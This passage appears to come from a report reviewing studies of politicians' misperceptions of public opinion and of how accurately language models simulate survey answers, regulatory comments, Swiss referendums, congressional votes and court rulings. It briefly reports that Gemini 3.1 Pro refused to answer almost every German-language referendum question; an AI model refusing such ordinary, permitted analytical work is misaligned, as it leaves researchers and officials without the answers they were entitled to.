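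These politicians misjudged which side the majority was on 29% of the time. In 70% of those cases, at least 60% of people with an opinion were on the same side, so close calls don't explain most of these mistakes. The politicians' estimates of public support were off by an average of 17.6 percentage points. An underestimate of that size would make the rent cap's 62% support look like 44%, and a councillor who wanted to follow the public would vote against it.

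Ordinary citizens who made the same guesses were off by 20.9 points, only about three points more than politicians. Politicians were no more accurate about their own party's voters than about the general public, so a focus on their own supporters doesn't explain their errors.

Walgrave and colleagues also compared politicians with random guesses, but random guesses are easy to beat. If a share *p* of people support a policy, a random guess between 0% and 100% is off by an average of 25 + 100(*p* − 0.5)² points. The researchers put this average at 28.6 points for the policies in Wallonia, the French-speaking part of Belgium. Someone there who answered "50%" to every question would therefore have been off by an average of at most √0.036, or 19 points, which is close to the politicians' overall average error of 17.6 points.

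Politicians outside the United States also overestimate how conservative the public is. About four in five of those interviewed did so, with shares ranging from 64% in Wallonia to 92% in Canada. On immigration, however, politicians in Canada and Germany thought the public was more liberal than it was. Unlike in the United States, politicians on the right did not consistently make larger errors than those on the left.

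The American result transfers to these four countries better than the American explanation does. People there with conservative opinions were not consistently more likely to have contacted a politician, except about pensions. An AI adviser's developers therefore can't assume that reweighting an office's mail by party would remove the bias everywhere.

### Giving legislators real opinion data

In 2008, New Mexico's legislature met for a special summer session on the governor's spending proposals. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinions.

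The survey didn't need to be very precise to be useful. New Mexico has 70 House districts, so an even spread of respondents would give about 150 in each and a margin of error of about 8 points, much smaller than the errors politicians typically make when they guess what their constituents want.

In *Information Spillovers*, Coppock (2014) pointed out that legislators may have shared the survey results with each other. If a legislator who received the results told a colleague who hadn't, both might change their votes, and comparing them would understate the survey's effect. Coppock later corrected an error in his analysis and concluded that the experiment was too small to detect such sharing.

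A larger effort had much less success. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 state legislators to use an online dashboard showing what their constituents thought about various policies. Despite extensive outreach, only 11% opened it in the first study and 2.3% in the second. Democrats and legislators from wealthier districts were the most likely to open it. Those who opened it were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions afterwards.

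Several differences between the experiments could explain the results:

- **Delivery.** The New Mexico legislators received their results, while Kalla and Porter's had to go and find them.
- **Timing.** The New Mexico survey concerned proposals on which legislators were about to vote. A dashboard about many policies may have been of no immediate use.
- **Novelty.** Legislators probably had few fixed beliefs about what their districts thought of a new set of spending proposals. On familiar national issues they may have trusted their own impressions over a researcher's estimate.
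- **Outcome.** Butler and Nickerson measured votes, whereas Kalla and Porter measured what legislators believed about opinion. A legislator could use a poll to decide one vote and soon forget the number.

Chance may also have played a part, since New Mexico has only 112 legislators and a few unusual votes could change the result. The null result is uncertain too, since 11% of 2,346 is only about 260 people. It isn't clear from the experiments which difference mattered most, but the low uptake is clear enough to affect how a government should use an AI adviser. Suppose legislators misjudge the majority 29% of the time, as in Europe and Canada, and 11% of them open a dashboard. If opening it is unrelated to misjudging the majority, the dashboard reaches a mistaken legislator in only about 3 decisions out of 100. An adviser that put the same figures in a briefing everyone already read would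 reach the mistaken legislator in all 29, although some of those legislators would disbelieve the figures or vote the same way anyway.

Legislators do respond to some corrections. Druckman, Kang and colleagues found in *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators’ support for undemocratic practices* that legislators changed their own stated views when they learned that they had been wrong about the other party's supporters. That is encouraging, but a politician risks less by changing a survey answer than by changing a vote.

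### Information or incentives

Even an official who believes a poll may have little reason to act on it. Soontjens and Persson (2024), in *Lacking Incentives, Not Information*, argue that this is why politicians tend to respond less to lower-income citizens. If they are right, an adviser could report exactly what poorer households want and policy would hardly change. In the rent-cap case, councillors might already know that 70% of those households favour the cap and still vote with the landlords.

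There is also evidence that politicians' poor information about public opinion is part of the problem. In *Are poor people poorly heard?*, Sevenans, Marié and colleagues (2025) compared politicians' guesses about what the public wants with the preferences of different social groups. On socio-economic issues, which matter most for inequality, the guesses were closer to the preferences of richer people than to those of poorer people. Right-wing politicians were especially likely to have richer groups in mind when estimating the views of their own party's voters.

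Politicians have an obvious electoral incentive to favour richer people, who are more likely to vote. *Poor choices?* reports that high-income voters also more often choose parties close to their own positions and see their preferred parties in government, but that these advantages don't explain why policy matches their opinions better. This counts against a simple electoral version of the incentives argument, but leaves open other incentives, such as campaign donations, and the possibility that politicians wrongly believe poorer voters won't punish them.

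Lack of information and lack of incentive can also have the same cause. A politician who expects nothing from poorer voters has no reason to find out what they think, and so makes larger errors about their views. Correcting those errors once wouldn't remove their cause. The same lack of incentive could be why so few legislators opened Kalla and Porter's dashboard.

Constituents who contact legislators often inform and pressure them at the same time. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents changed how legislators voted. Legislators learned from the calls what some people wanted and that those people were paying attention. An AI adviser's private summary provides only the information. Publishing the summary would add some pressure, because residents and journalists could then compare it with the vote.

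Researchers could repeat the New Mexico experiment with opinion broken down by income to test whether legislators lack information about poorer constituents' views or lack an incentive to follow them. They could give some legislators the figures privately, give others the same figures and publish them, and give a third group nothing. If the private figures led legislators to vote more in line with poorer constituents' views, those legislators had lacked information, whereas if only the published figures had that effect, they had lacked an incentive.

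Fastenrath and Marx (2025), in *The Role of Preference Formation and Perception in Unequal Representation*, argue that research on how accurately politicians perceive public opinion misses their broader assumptions about it, such as how firmly people hold a view and how much they care. In about 30 interviews on taxing the rich, members of the German parliament described lower-class citizens as indifferent or even hostile to higher taxes. A politician with that belief could accept a poll showing majority support and still conclude that nobody would mind if the tax failed. To inform such a politician, an adviser would have to report how strongly people felt and whether they gave the same answer when asked again, as well as the percentage in favor.

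## Tests of how well language models report public opinion

A language model can estimate in seconds what a good survey of a city would take weeks to measure. If such estimates were reliable, an official could check public opinion on every clause of a draft rule. Researchers have tested the estimates by asking models questions that pollsters had already asked real people and comparing the answers.

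### Four ways to ask

The simplest method is to ask the model the survey question and record its own answer, which is its default stance. In persona prompting, which many researchers call silicon sampling, the model answers as many different people in turn, and researchers count the answers. Researchers can also ask the model directly for a distribution, meaning the percentage of a group that would choose each answer. Or they can first fine-tune the model, which means training it further on real survey answers.

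For the rent cap, an official could ask "Should the council adopt the cap?", "You are a 70-year-old tenant. Should the council adopt the cap?" or "What percentage of tenants over 65 want the cap?" The official could put any of these questions to a model fine-tuned on residents' answers to earlier questions.

### Measuring the error

Surveys usually offer several ordered answers, so comparing only the percentage in favour is often too crude. A common alternative, the earth mover's distance, treats each distribution of answers as a pile of earth and measures how much earth has to move, and how far, to turn the predicted pile into the real one. With *K* ordered answers, let *P*ⱼ be the predicted share of people who choose answer *j* or a lower one, and *Q*ⱼ the real share. The distance is the sum of the gaps |*P*ⱼ − *Q*ⱼ| for *j* = 1 to *K* − 1, divided by *K* − 1. It is 0 for a perfect prediction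 and 1 if the prediction puts everyone at one end of the scale and everyone is actually at the other.

Suppose two models predict the result of the rent-cap survey:

| Answer | Survey | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Oppose | 18% | 28% | 0% |
| Support | 32% | 42% | 100% |
| Strongly support | 30% | 20% | 0% |

The running totals from the top are 20%, 38% and 70% for the survey and 10%, 38% and 80% for model A. The gaps are 10, 0 and 10 points, so the distance is 0.20 / 3, or about 0.07. Model A matches the survey's 62% support but understates how strongly people feel. Model B's distance is (0.20 + 0.38 + 0.30) / 3, or about 0.29. If the answers are scored from 0 to 100, model B's average is only 9 points too high, so a test that compared averages would miss most of its error.

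### Whose views the early models matched

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' own answers to 1,498 Pew Research Center poll questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. The typical mismatch was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

The researchers report in their summary for Stanford HAI that models trained on human ratings represented the general public less well than models without this training. They also list groups whose views the models reflected poorly, including people aged 65 and over, widowed people and regular worshippers. One model trained on human ratings, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. No sizeable group of Americans is that unanimous, so the model misrepresented the disagreement within groups as well as the balance between them.

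Telling a model to answer as a member of a group brought its answers somewhat closer to that group's but didn't remove the mismatch. Some models that were generally liberal gave conservative answers about religion, so a developer couldn't correct these models by making every answer more conservative.

### Simulated people or estimated percentages

Those models are long out of date, but disagreement is still missing from newer models' answers. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared persona prompting with asking for percentages. They used 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans, divided into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race. For each question and group, they asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to answer 20 times as a random member of the group. They also asked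 it once for the percentage of the group that would give each answer.

The single request was closer than persona prompting to the real distribution in 77% of the 1,680 cases. Its error in the average answer was typically about 15 points on a scale from 0 to 100, about 10 points smaller than persona prompting's. (Gong and colleagues also give an average earth mover's distance of 0.090. They must have scaled it differently from the definition above, under which the distance can't be smaller than the error in the average answer.) Persona prompting did better for some groups whose members nearly all agreed, because it often produced the same answer all 20 times.

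*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used 100 Pew questions and repeated each combination of persona and question 50 times. In 57% of combinations, the model never varied its answer. A model may be able to state that 70% of a group favours something, but when it answers as one member of that group, it picks the most likely answer nearly every time.

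In the rent-cap example, if a model always picked the most likely answer, every persona in the lower four-fifths of the income scale would say yes and every persona in the top fifth would say no. However many residents it simulated, the survey would show 80% support instead of 62%, and a gap of 100 points between the income groups instead of 40.

In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) measured the lost variety in another way. About 3,300 adults in Chile, France and Brazil had chosen between pairs of policy proposals, and the researchers used three families of models to simulate those people choosing between the same pairs. They then mapped the real and simulated people, placing those who made similar choices close together. The variance of the simulated people's positions was between 0.4%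 and 10.5% of the real variance. Since variance is an average squared distance, simulated people were typically between 6% and 32% as far from the centre of the map as real people were.

The simulated choices were also sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed between 12% and 31% of the choices. One model received each person's political position as a bare number on a left-right scale. In Chile, the proposals that its simulated left favoured more than its simulated right tended to be those that the real left favoured less than the real right (a correlation of about −0.45). When the researchers labelled the ends of the scale "extreme left" and "extreme right", the correlation rose to about 0.4, but the simulated choices matched those of the actual individuals only about four percentage points more often.

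Besides its accuracy, asking a model for percentages produces more predictable errors than persona prompting does. Gong and colleagues could predict about half the variation in this method's errors on new questions from the question's wording and the group concerned, but none of the variation in persona prompting's errors. An official could therefore use the model where its error is likely to be small and pay for interviews elsewhere. More of those interviews would need to be with conservatives, because the error in the average answer was 5 to 7 points larger for them than for moderates.

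### Good totals from bad groups

In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) gave models the profiles of respondents to a 2021 survey of more than 17,000 Americans and asked for each person's view on 30 policies. The paper is an unfinished draft. Its abstract mentions 18 models, but the paper gives results for about 30.

The best models matched individuals' answers 72% of the time. Errors in total support averaged between 8 and 24 percentage points, depending on the model. These errors are too large for the models to replace a survey, but most of the models were more accurate than the politicians whom Walgrave and colleagues interviewed, who were off by an average of 17.6 points. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was off by 8 points on average and got the majority's position wrong on 5 of the 30 policies (17%), whereas the politicians got it wrong 29% of the time. Although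 the comparison favours the models, which had a realistic mix of profiles to work from and may have been trained on the survey's results, a model's estimate can still be more accurate than a politician's.

The totals hide much larger errors about each party's supporters. The table gives the median error in percentage points for five of the models:

| Model | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
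|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.7 | 11.8 | 15.2 | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.4 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |

A total can be this much more accurate than its parts only if the errors cancel. If a model overstates Democrats' support for a policy and Republicans' opposition to it, the total may be about right. Shor and colleagues found that models relied heavily on the party in each profile and much less on anything else. Errors were largest for Republicans in every model except GPT-5 mini. Most of these studies used small or older models, so current ones may do better, but newer models aren't always more accurate. Gemini 3 Flash had larger errors than its predecessor for both Democrats and Republicans.

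Shor and colleagues reject the common recommendation to use simulated respondents for people whom pollsters struggle to reach, citing Black Republicans among other groups. Their results for GPT-3.5 only partly support this position. The model correctly predicted which side most Black Republicans took on only half of the policies, compared with 80% for Republicans as a whole. But its average error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans (27 points, compared with 30), and the survey included only 121 of them, so the percentages used to check the model are uncertain too.

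The order of the facts in a profile also mattered. Shor and colleagues shuffled the details in 200 respondents' profiles 100 times without rewording them. GPT-3.5's estimate of support for cutting police spending ranged from 36% to 52%, enough to change which side had the majority. For each of the 30 policies, the estimates varied by between 6 and 20 points. They ran this test on only one old model, but Fuentes-Jofre and Candia's test with swapped proposals suggests that later models have a similar problem.

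### Attempts to make simulated groups fairer

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, looked for ways to reduce such errors. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B vote as real respondents to surveys on the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. For 2020, both models were right about 85% of individuals and within about 3 points on the overall vote share. But in all three elections, Claude's simulated votes were 8 to 11 points too Republican for men and too Democratic for women, so the simulated gap between men and women was about three times the real one.

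Asking five times and taking the majority answer did not help, since Claude gave the same vote all five times for more than 99% of people. An instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community made some errors worse. Claude's predictions for Native American voters in 2020 were 12 points too Democratic without the instruction and 26 points too Democratic with it. That group had only 89 people, but the direction of the change makes sense because the instruction encourages the model to give more weight to a label it was already over-using.

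Leaving some details out of the profiles worked better. Without gender, Claude's largest error for a gender group in 2020 fell from 10.7 points to 6.2. Without education, its largest error for an education group fell from 10.9 to 3.9. But without race, its estimate for Black voters was 18.5 points too Republican. Race added information about votes that ideology, age and schooling did not, while gender mostly triggered a stereotype. A developer can't tell in advance which details will help and has to compare the model's answers with real ones.

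Models can also make groups too similar. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, gave six models the profiles of 978 Americans and asked 20 questions about climate change. The models overstated concern among the less concerned groups and understated it among the more concerned groups. They also appeared to apply the same difference between men and women to every racial group. This was about right for White and Hispanic Americans but not for Black Americans. Checking gender and race separately could miss this error.

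No single correction would fix all of these errors. Shrinking every simulated gap by two thirds, for example, would correct Claude's gender gap in voting, but it would distort its racial gaps, which were already close to the real ones, and make the climate results worse. The groups most likely to be simulated inaccurately also vary by country. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study of Singapore in which simulated answers were most accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

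A model that gets the percentage right on every question may still combine answers in ways that real people don't. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) compares complete sets of answers instead of single questions. Under its main settings, every model did worse than a crude method that draws each answer separately, ignoring any link between a person's views on different issues. A standard statistical technique that preserves those links beat the models under all settings. Only complete sets of answers can reveal an Ostrogorski paradox, so an adviser that relied on simulated residents could easily miss one.

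Language models reproduce people's survey answers more accurately when given more detail about each person. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) gave models the transcripts of two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans. The models then reproduced those people's answers to a long-running social survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook it two weeks later. This method still requires interviewing each person at length.

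### Training a model on policy choices

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tests whether fine-tuning can give each citizen a software agent that predicts their views on policies they haven't considered. The data are 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, made by 267 volunteers on a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro.

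He fine-tuned six models on half of the volunteers and tested them on the other half, giving them only characteristics such as age, education, location and political orientation. The best model, Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, predicted 76.7% of choices correctly. In most cases the models beat a rule that assumes left-wingers always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. They could also predict choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which that rule can't do. All six were more accurate for liberals and for people with a college education.

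The models had seen the proposals in training, though not the volunteers they were tested on. A model could therefore score well by learning which of the 67 proposals are generally popular, which is useful but doesn't require knowing what any particular citizen thinks. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia checked this possibility in Chile with models that had no such training. A rule that always picked the more popular proposal was right 67.9% of the time, while the models were right between 53.0% and 61.4% of the time when answering as particular people. Gudiño-Rosero's comparison with party lines doesn't rule out the possibility that his models scored well by learning which proposals are popular.

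His test of collective opinion is harder to dismiss. He ranked the proposals by how often a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, chose them. This ranking accounted for about 30% of the variation in the proposals' popularity among all 267 volunteers. Adding a model's predictions for about 50 more people raised that to about 75%. Thirteen people's choices give little information about 67 proposals, so the model must have contributed something, perhaps by recognising which proposals resemble each other. When he used a quarter of the volunteers, the model's predictions added 7 to 10 percentage points. The full group were volunteers on a website, not a representative sample of Brazilians.

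### Remembered polls and new proposals

Models train on text that includes many published polls. A model that was trained on the figure for background checks on gun sales can repeat it without being able to estimate opinion on anything else, and officials mostly need advice on proposals that nobody has polled. Gong and colleagues' survey came out in March 2023, and their model's training data ran to October of that year. They think it unlikely that the data included breakdowns for their 20 groups, but can't rule it out. Shor and colleagues chose a 2021 survey because every model would have data from that year.

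*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) tests language models on questions they can't have seen, using a survey in Mandarin. The best model matched the respondent's exact answer 52% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing, 47% for always choosing the most common answer, and 58% for a conventional statistical model trained on the same population. The last two methods require survey answers from that population, which the language model did not have. The researchers don't consider the language model accurate enough to replace a survey.

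Researchers can also test whether a model is relying on memory by giving it false information. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, tested four models on a more indirect kind of opinion, what people think others want. Worldwide, 69% of people say they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but they believe only 43% of others would. The models had to predict this belief in each of 125 countries.

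When the models were given facts about each country, including the true share of people willing to pay, Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by about 5 percentage points, much the same as ordinary regression. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were off by 13 to 15 points because they gave the true share too much weight. All the models did worse in poorer countries and in countries where fewer people use the internet, as one would expect if they depend on what people write online.

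The researchers then attached the wrong country names to the facts. Claude's error hardly changed, although it should have grown much larger if Claude had been recalling stored figures for the named countries. They also reversed the willingness figures, so that countries with high willingness appeared to have low willingness. This clearly increased the errors of the other three models. Claude's error rose by only 0.8 points, which could be chance, so it is less clear that Claude, the most accurate model, was reasoning from the willingness figure. When given only a country's name, Claude was off by 7.6 points, so it already had some relevant knowledge.

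Polls in a model's training data can help it estimate opinion elsewhere. Ten polls on rent control in other cities, for example, are a sensible starting point for estimating opinion in an eleventh. But the eleventh city may differ from the others, perhaps because its last rent cap went badly, and the model's answer would look just as confident. A ministry could test for this by comparing the model's errors on questions from the ministry's own unpublished surveys with its errors on well-known polls.

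### Correcting a model with a small survey

If nobody can be sure how wrong a model is on a new proposal, a government can measure the error as it goes. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, apply a method called prediction-powered inference. It needs a small survey and a much larger file, such as a census, that describes people without recording their opinions. A model predicts an answer for everyone in both. The estimate is then

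(1/*N*) Σ *f*(*X*ⱼ) + (1/*n*) Σ [*Y*ᵢ − *f*(*X*ᵢ)]

where *f*(*X*) is the prediction for a person with characteristics *X*, *Y* is a real answer, *N* is the number of people in the large file and *n* is the number in the survey. The left-hand sum gives the average prediction for the whole population. The right-hand sum measures how far the predictions missed among people who really answered.

Suppose a city has records of 100,000 households and surveys 500 of them about the rent cap. The model predicts 74% support across the whole city. Among the 500, it predicts 73%, but 61% say yes. The model is 12 points too high for the surveyed households, so the citywide estimate is 74 − 12 = 62%. If the model's predictions were another 10 points too high for everyone, the citywide prediction would be 84% and the correction would be 22 points, so the estimate would still be 62%.

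The estimate is 62% rather than the survey's 61% because the survey happened to include slightly too few of the kinds of household that the model predicts will favour the cap. Correcting for such chance imbalances makes the estimate more precise. If the predictions account for a share *R*² of the variation in people's answers, a survey of *n* people becomes as precise as one of about *n* / (1 − *R*²). With an *R*² of 0.10, 500 interviews give the same precision as about 556 would without the predictions.

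In practice, language models add less than that. Wei and Zhu tried the method on 37 questions, mostly about opinions, from a 2022 survey of 3,544 Americans, with census records for 3.4 million people as the large file. The best language model made the survey as precise as one 2.8% larger, while a conventional model trained on earlier rounds of the survey made it as precise as one 7.5% larger. For the city, that would equal 14 extra interviews from the language model or about 38 from the conventional one. Census records don't include party or ideology, the details models rely on most, so richer records might raise these figures, though with some loss of privacy.

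Wei and Zhu think language models will be most useful for new questions, where a conventional model has no earlier answers to learn from. GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a conventional model trained on nearly 1,000 answers. But surveys have included that question for decades, and much published research describes who reports good health, so this result doesn't show how well a language model would predict opinion on a new proposal.

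For such a proposal, correcting the model's errors matters more than the added precision. If the model's predictions about the rent cap are useless, the formula still gives an unbiased estimate, and the city loses little beyond the cost of running the model. Very bad predictions can make the estimate less precise than the survey alone, so the city should compare the two. Gudiño-Rosero's method lacks this safeguard because it adds predicted choices to real ones without checking how far off the predictions are.

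The correction depends on the quality of the survey. If landlords refuse to take part, the formula won't reveal that they are missing. Small groups also need enough interviews of their own, because the error measured across the whole city may be quite different from the error for disabled tenants. If 30 of the 500 respondents are disabled tenants, the margin of error for their support is about 18 points from the survey alone, and the surest way to reduce it is to interview more of them.

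## Comparisons of model answers with bills, votes, rulings and comments

Officials who ask a model how a draft rule should change usually do not tell it whether to represent public opinion, likely outcomes or the law. Researchers have compared models' answers to such questions with comments sent to regulators, referendum results, legislators' votes and court rulings. These comparisons give some idea of which of the three a model's answers come closest to when nobody has chosen one.

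### Comments on US regulations

The largest comparison uses DOCKET, a dataset drawn from the American notice-and-comment process. Spangher and colleagues collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026, along with 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final ones. About 30.6 million comments went to the Federal Communications Commission, which received some 25 million in a single 2017 dispute over internet regulation. Many of those were copies of a campaign's template, so the researchers grouped near-identical comments and analysed one from each group.

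They then used language models to split each proposed rule into provisions, such as a duty to file a report, and each comment into claims, such as "small firms need longer to comply". To link claims to provisions, one program retrieved pairs with similar meanings, a second scored them, and GPT-5-mini classified the promising ones as matches or non-matches. A team member had already identified about 1,200 links between comments and official replies in the 2017 dispute, and the method recovered 88% of them. It may work less well elsewhere. The scoring program did very badly on test pairs from six agencies, although each agency had at most 25 true matches.

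The researchers tested five language models on 558 dockets, the files an agency keeps on each rule. These contained 43,371 different claims by real commenters. The five models suggested changes to each proposed rule, and another model judged whether each suggestion made the same point as a real claim, an opposing point or neither.

Suppose a model makes 20 claims about a rule. Four make the same point as a real comment, two contradict a real comment, and 14 have no counterpart. Then 20% of the model's claims are ones that people also made. Its agreement with the commenters is 4 / (4 + 2), or 67%, because this measure leaves out the other 14. (The researchers count pairs of claims and calculate agreement for each type of commenter, but the idea is the same.)

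The share of a model's claims that people also made ranged from 18% for GPT-5 to 30% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The models made between 27% and 40% of the claims that people made, so an agency that read the models' feedback instead of the comments would miss most of what people told it. A claim that only a model made may still be a good one. The typical provision in the test attracted only two claims, so a sensible point could easily be missing from the comments, and an agency may learn more from a new point than from one it has already received.

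It would also misjudge how people felt about the rule. Only 5.1% of the models' claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30.4% of people's claims. Some of this difference may come from the question, which asked how the rule should change and so invited amendments more than demands to withdraw it. The models also commented on nearly every provision, while people concentrated on the few that mattered to them. About 60% of GPT-5-mini's claims were about procedure, compared with 16% of people's claims, and it hardly ever argued from experience or from what is right.

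The models' agreement varied with who had written the comment:

| Source of claims | Agreed most with | Agreed least with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Government bodies (68%) | Labour unions (38%) |
| GPT-5-mini | Government bodies (65%) | Labour unions (48%) |
| GPT-5 | Industry (68%) | Labour unions (61%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Government bodies (47%) | Labour unions (26%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Government bodies (68%) | Expert organisations (40%) |
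| Other human commenters | Individuals (86%) | Advocacy groups (71%) |

These percentages cover only the points both the model and the commenter addressed. GPT-4o-mini didn't address 68% of the points government bodies made. It agreed with them on 68% of the rest.

Spangher and colleagues add that human commenters also agree least with labour unions. Their table instead shows the lowest human agreement with advocacy groups, because the human comparison leaves out groups with fewer than ten pairs of claims, presumably including unions. If so, the human figure for unions rests on too few pairs to show how much of the disagreement is peculiar to models. The difference in subject matter is clearer, since three quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims.

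Asking models to write as particular kinds of commenter did little to correct this. The researchers had each model write as seven kinds, including a labour union, and pooled the results. The share of each model's claims that people also made changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. Agreement with unions changed by a few points for the GPT models and by 10 to 18 points for the Llama models. Most models covered more of what people had said, but mainly because they wrote three to six times as many claims.

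Giving GPT-5 facts from comments on other rules helped more, raising its share of matching claims from 18.1% to 24.7%. This suggests that the models needed instructions less than they needed information about what each group cares about. The researchers also suspect that the formal language of a proposed rule makes a model write more like the lawyers and officials who produce such documents, but they didn't test this. All five models are older than the best ones now available.

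The test measures stated preferences, but only those of people who chose to comment. DOCKET could also support a test of outcomes, because it links comments to agencies' replies and final rules. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. Researchers could check whether models' claims are more similar to the comments agencies accepted than to the ones they rejected. A model's agreement with industry doesn't show whether the model is good at forecasting final rules or simply biased.

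### Swiss referendums

Swiss citizens vote on national proposals up to four times a year and receive an official booklet explaining each one. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave nine leading models the booklet's short summary of each of 48 proposals voted on between March 2021 and March 2026, and required a yes or no answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer almost every time in German, the main test language, which left eight models.

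Agreement with the popular result ranged from 60.4% (29 of 48 proposals) for xAI's Grok 4.20 to 97.9% (47 of 48) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The models' yes and no counts imply that voters accepted 22 of the proposals, so a model that always answered "no" would have matched 26 results, or 54%, only slightly fewer than Grok.

GPT-5.4's score is hard to explain unless the model was reproducing results from its training data. It matched the outcome in 12 of the 13 votes where the winning side got 55% or less, as did one other model. Even good pollsters find votes that close hard to predict, and someone tossing a coin would get at least 12 right only about once in 585 attempts.

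Barmettler calls memory the most serious problem for this part of the study and tests for it by comparing how often each model matched the results of votes held before and after its release. Cohere's Command A matched 80% of the earlier results and 75% of the later ones, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick matched 75% and 62.5%. He treats the lack of a significant fall as evidence that the models weren't relying purely on memory. But each of these models had only eight later votes, so a single vote changes the later score by 12.5 points, and the test could easily miss a large effect. It also provides little evidence about GPT-5.4, whose score most needs explaining.

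The models looked more left-wing on a questionnaire than in the referendums. Barmettler gave 66 models the questions from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All the models were centre-left. The eight models also tested on the referendums agreed with the Social Democrats slightly more than with Die Mitte, a centrist party, on the questionnaire. In the referendums, their agreement with Die Mitte's voting recommendations was 22 percentage points higher than with the Social Democrats'. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict its direction in the referendums, though eight models are too few to rule out a modest link.

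His preferred explanation is that a questionnaire tests principles, while a referendum tests a particular bill with costs. Parties on the left recommend change more often, so a model that becomes more cautious about change (status quo bias) will agree with them less, even if it has no particular objection to left-wing policies. Two models fit this account well. Grok answered yes to three proposals and Mistral Large to eight, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

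That explanation fits the other six models less well. They said yes to between 45% and 65% of the proposals, while voters accepted 46%, so most of them weren't unusually cautious. Memory might explain part of their shift instead. A model that had memorised every result would agree with each party exactly as often as that party was on the winning side, and parties near the centre usually win more often than those at either end. Remembering results would therefore determine which party a model agrees with, although Barmettler argues that it wouldn't.

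The language of the question affected Llama's answers much more than GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 47 of the 48 proposals. Llama answered yes to 65% of the proposals in German and 94% in Italian, so a multilingual government could get opposite advice from one model on the same proposal.

Even without the problem of memory, these referendums couldn't show whether a model follows stated preferences or outcomes, because the popular vote decides the outcome. The government's recommendation is a better indication of what officials want. The models agreed with it on between 48% and 89% of the proposals. DeepSeek V3.2 agreed most often, but it agreed with Die Mitte almost as often, so it may have been centrist rather than deferential. A more useful analysis would look only at proposals on which voters rejected the government's advice.

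### Bills and court cases in the United States

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. They told each model to pretend to be a member of the House of Representatives and vote on 1,221 bills and resolutions that had reached the floor of Congress since 2007. They also told it to decide 1,749 Supreme Court cases as a justice and answer 46 survey questions as a voter.

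Political scientists place legislators on a left-right scale based on who votes with whom. On this scale, most of the models fell between the two parties. Every model was to the left of moderate conservative justices such as John Roberts. Yet most models agreed with justices appointed by Democratic presidents about as often as with those appointed by Republican presidents, because many of the cases were unanimous or nearly so. On the survey questions, every model was on the Democratic side, and some were further left than the average strong Democrat.

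As in Switzerland, the models seemed more centrist when they voted on bills than when they answered survey questions. But the two tests also differed in the model's role, the questions and the people used for comparison. Members of Congress are also so far apart that a model with a mixed record will fall between them, even if it takes strong positions on both sides. In the survey, for example, Mistral Large was liberal on health care, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing, a split that can be lost in an average.

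A ministry therefore can't rely on a general description of a model as moderate. It would need to test the model on the policy area where it will be used.

Few studies compare a model's answers with both public opinion and an official decision on the same questions. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) does so for 32 Supreme Court cases, using a survey in which at least 1,500 Americans gave their view of each. In one case, the Court ruled that states could not ban in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic, and 54% of respondents agreed (77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats).

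The researchers asked eight models about each case 30 times. They compared the share of answers that supported the Court's ruling with the shares of the public and of the justices who supported it. They also searched five large collections of training text for documents about each case and used Llama 3 70B to score how far each document supported the ruling.

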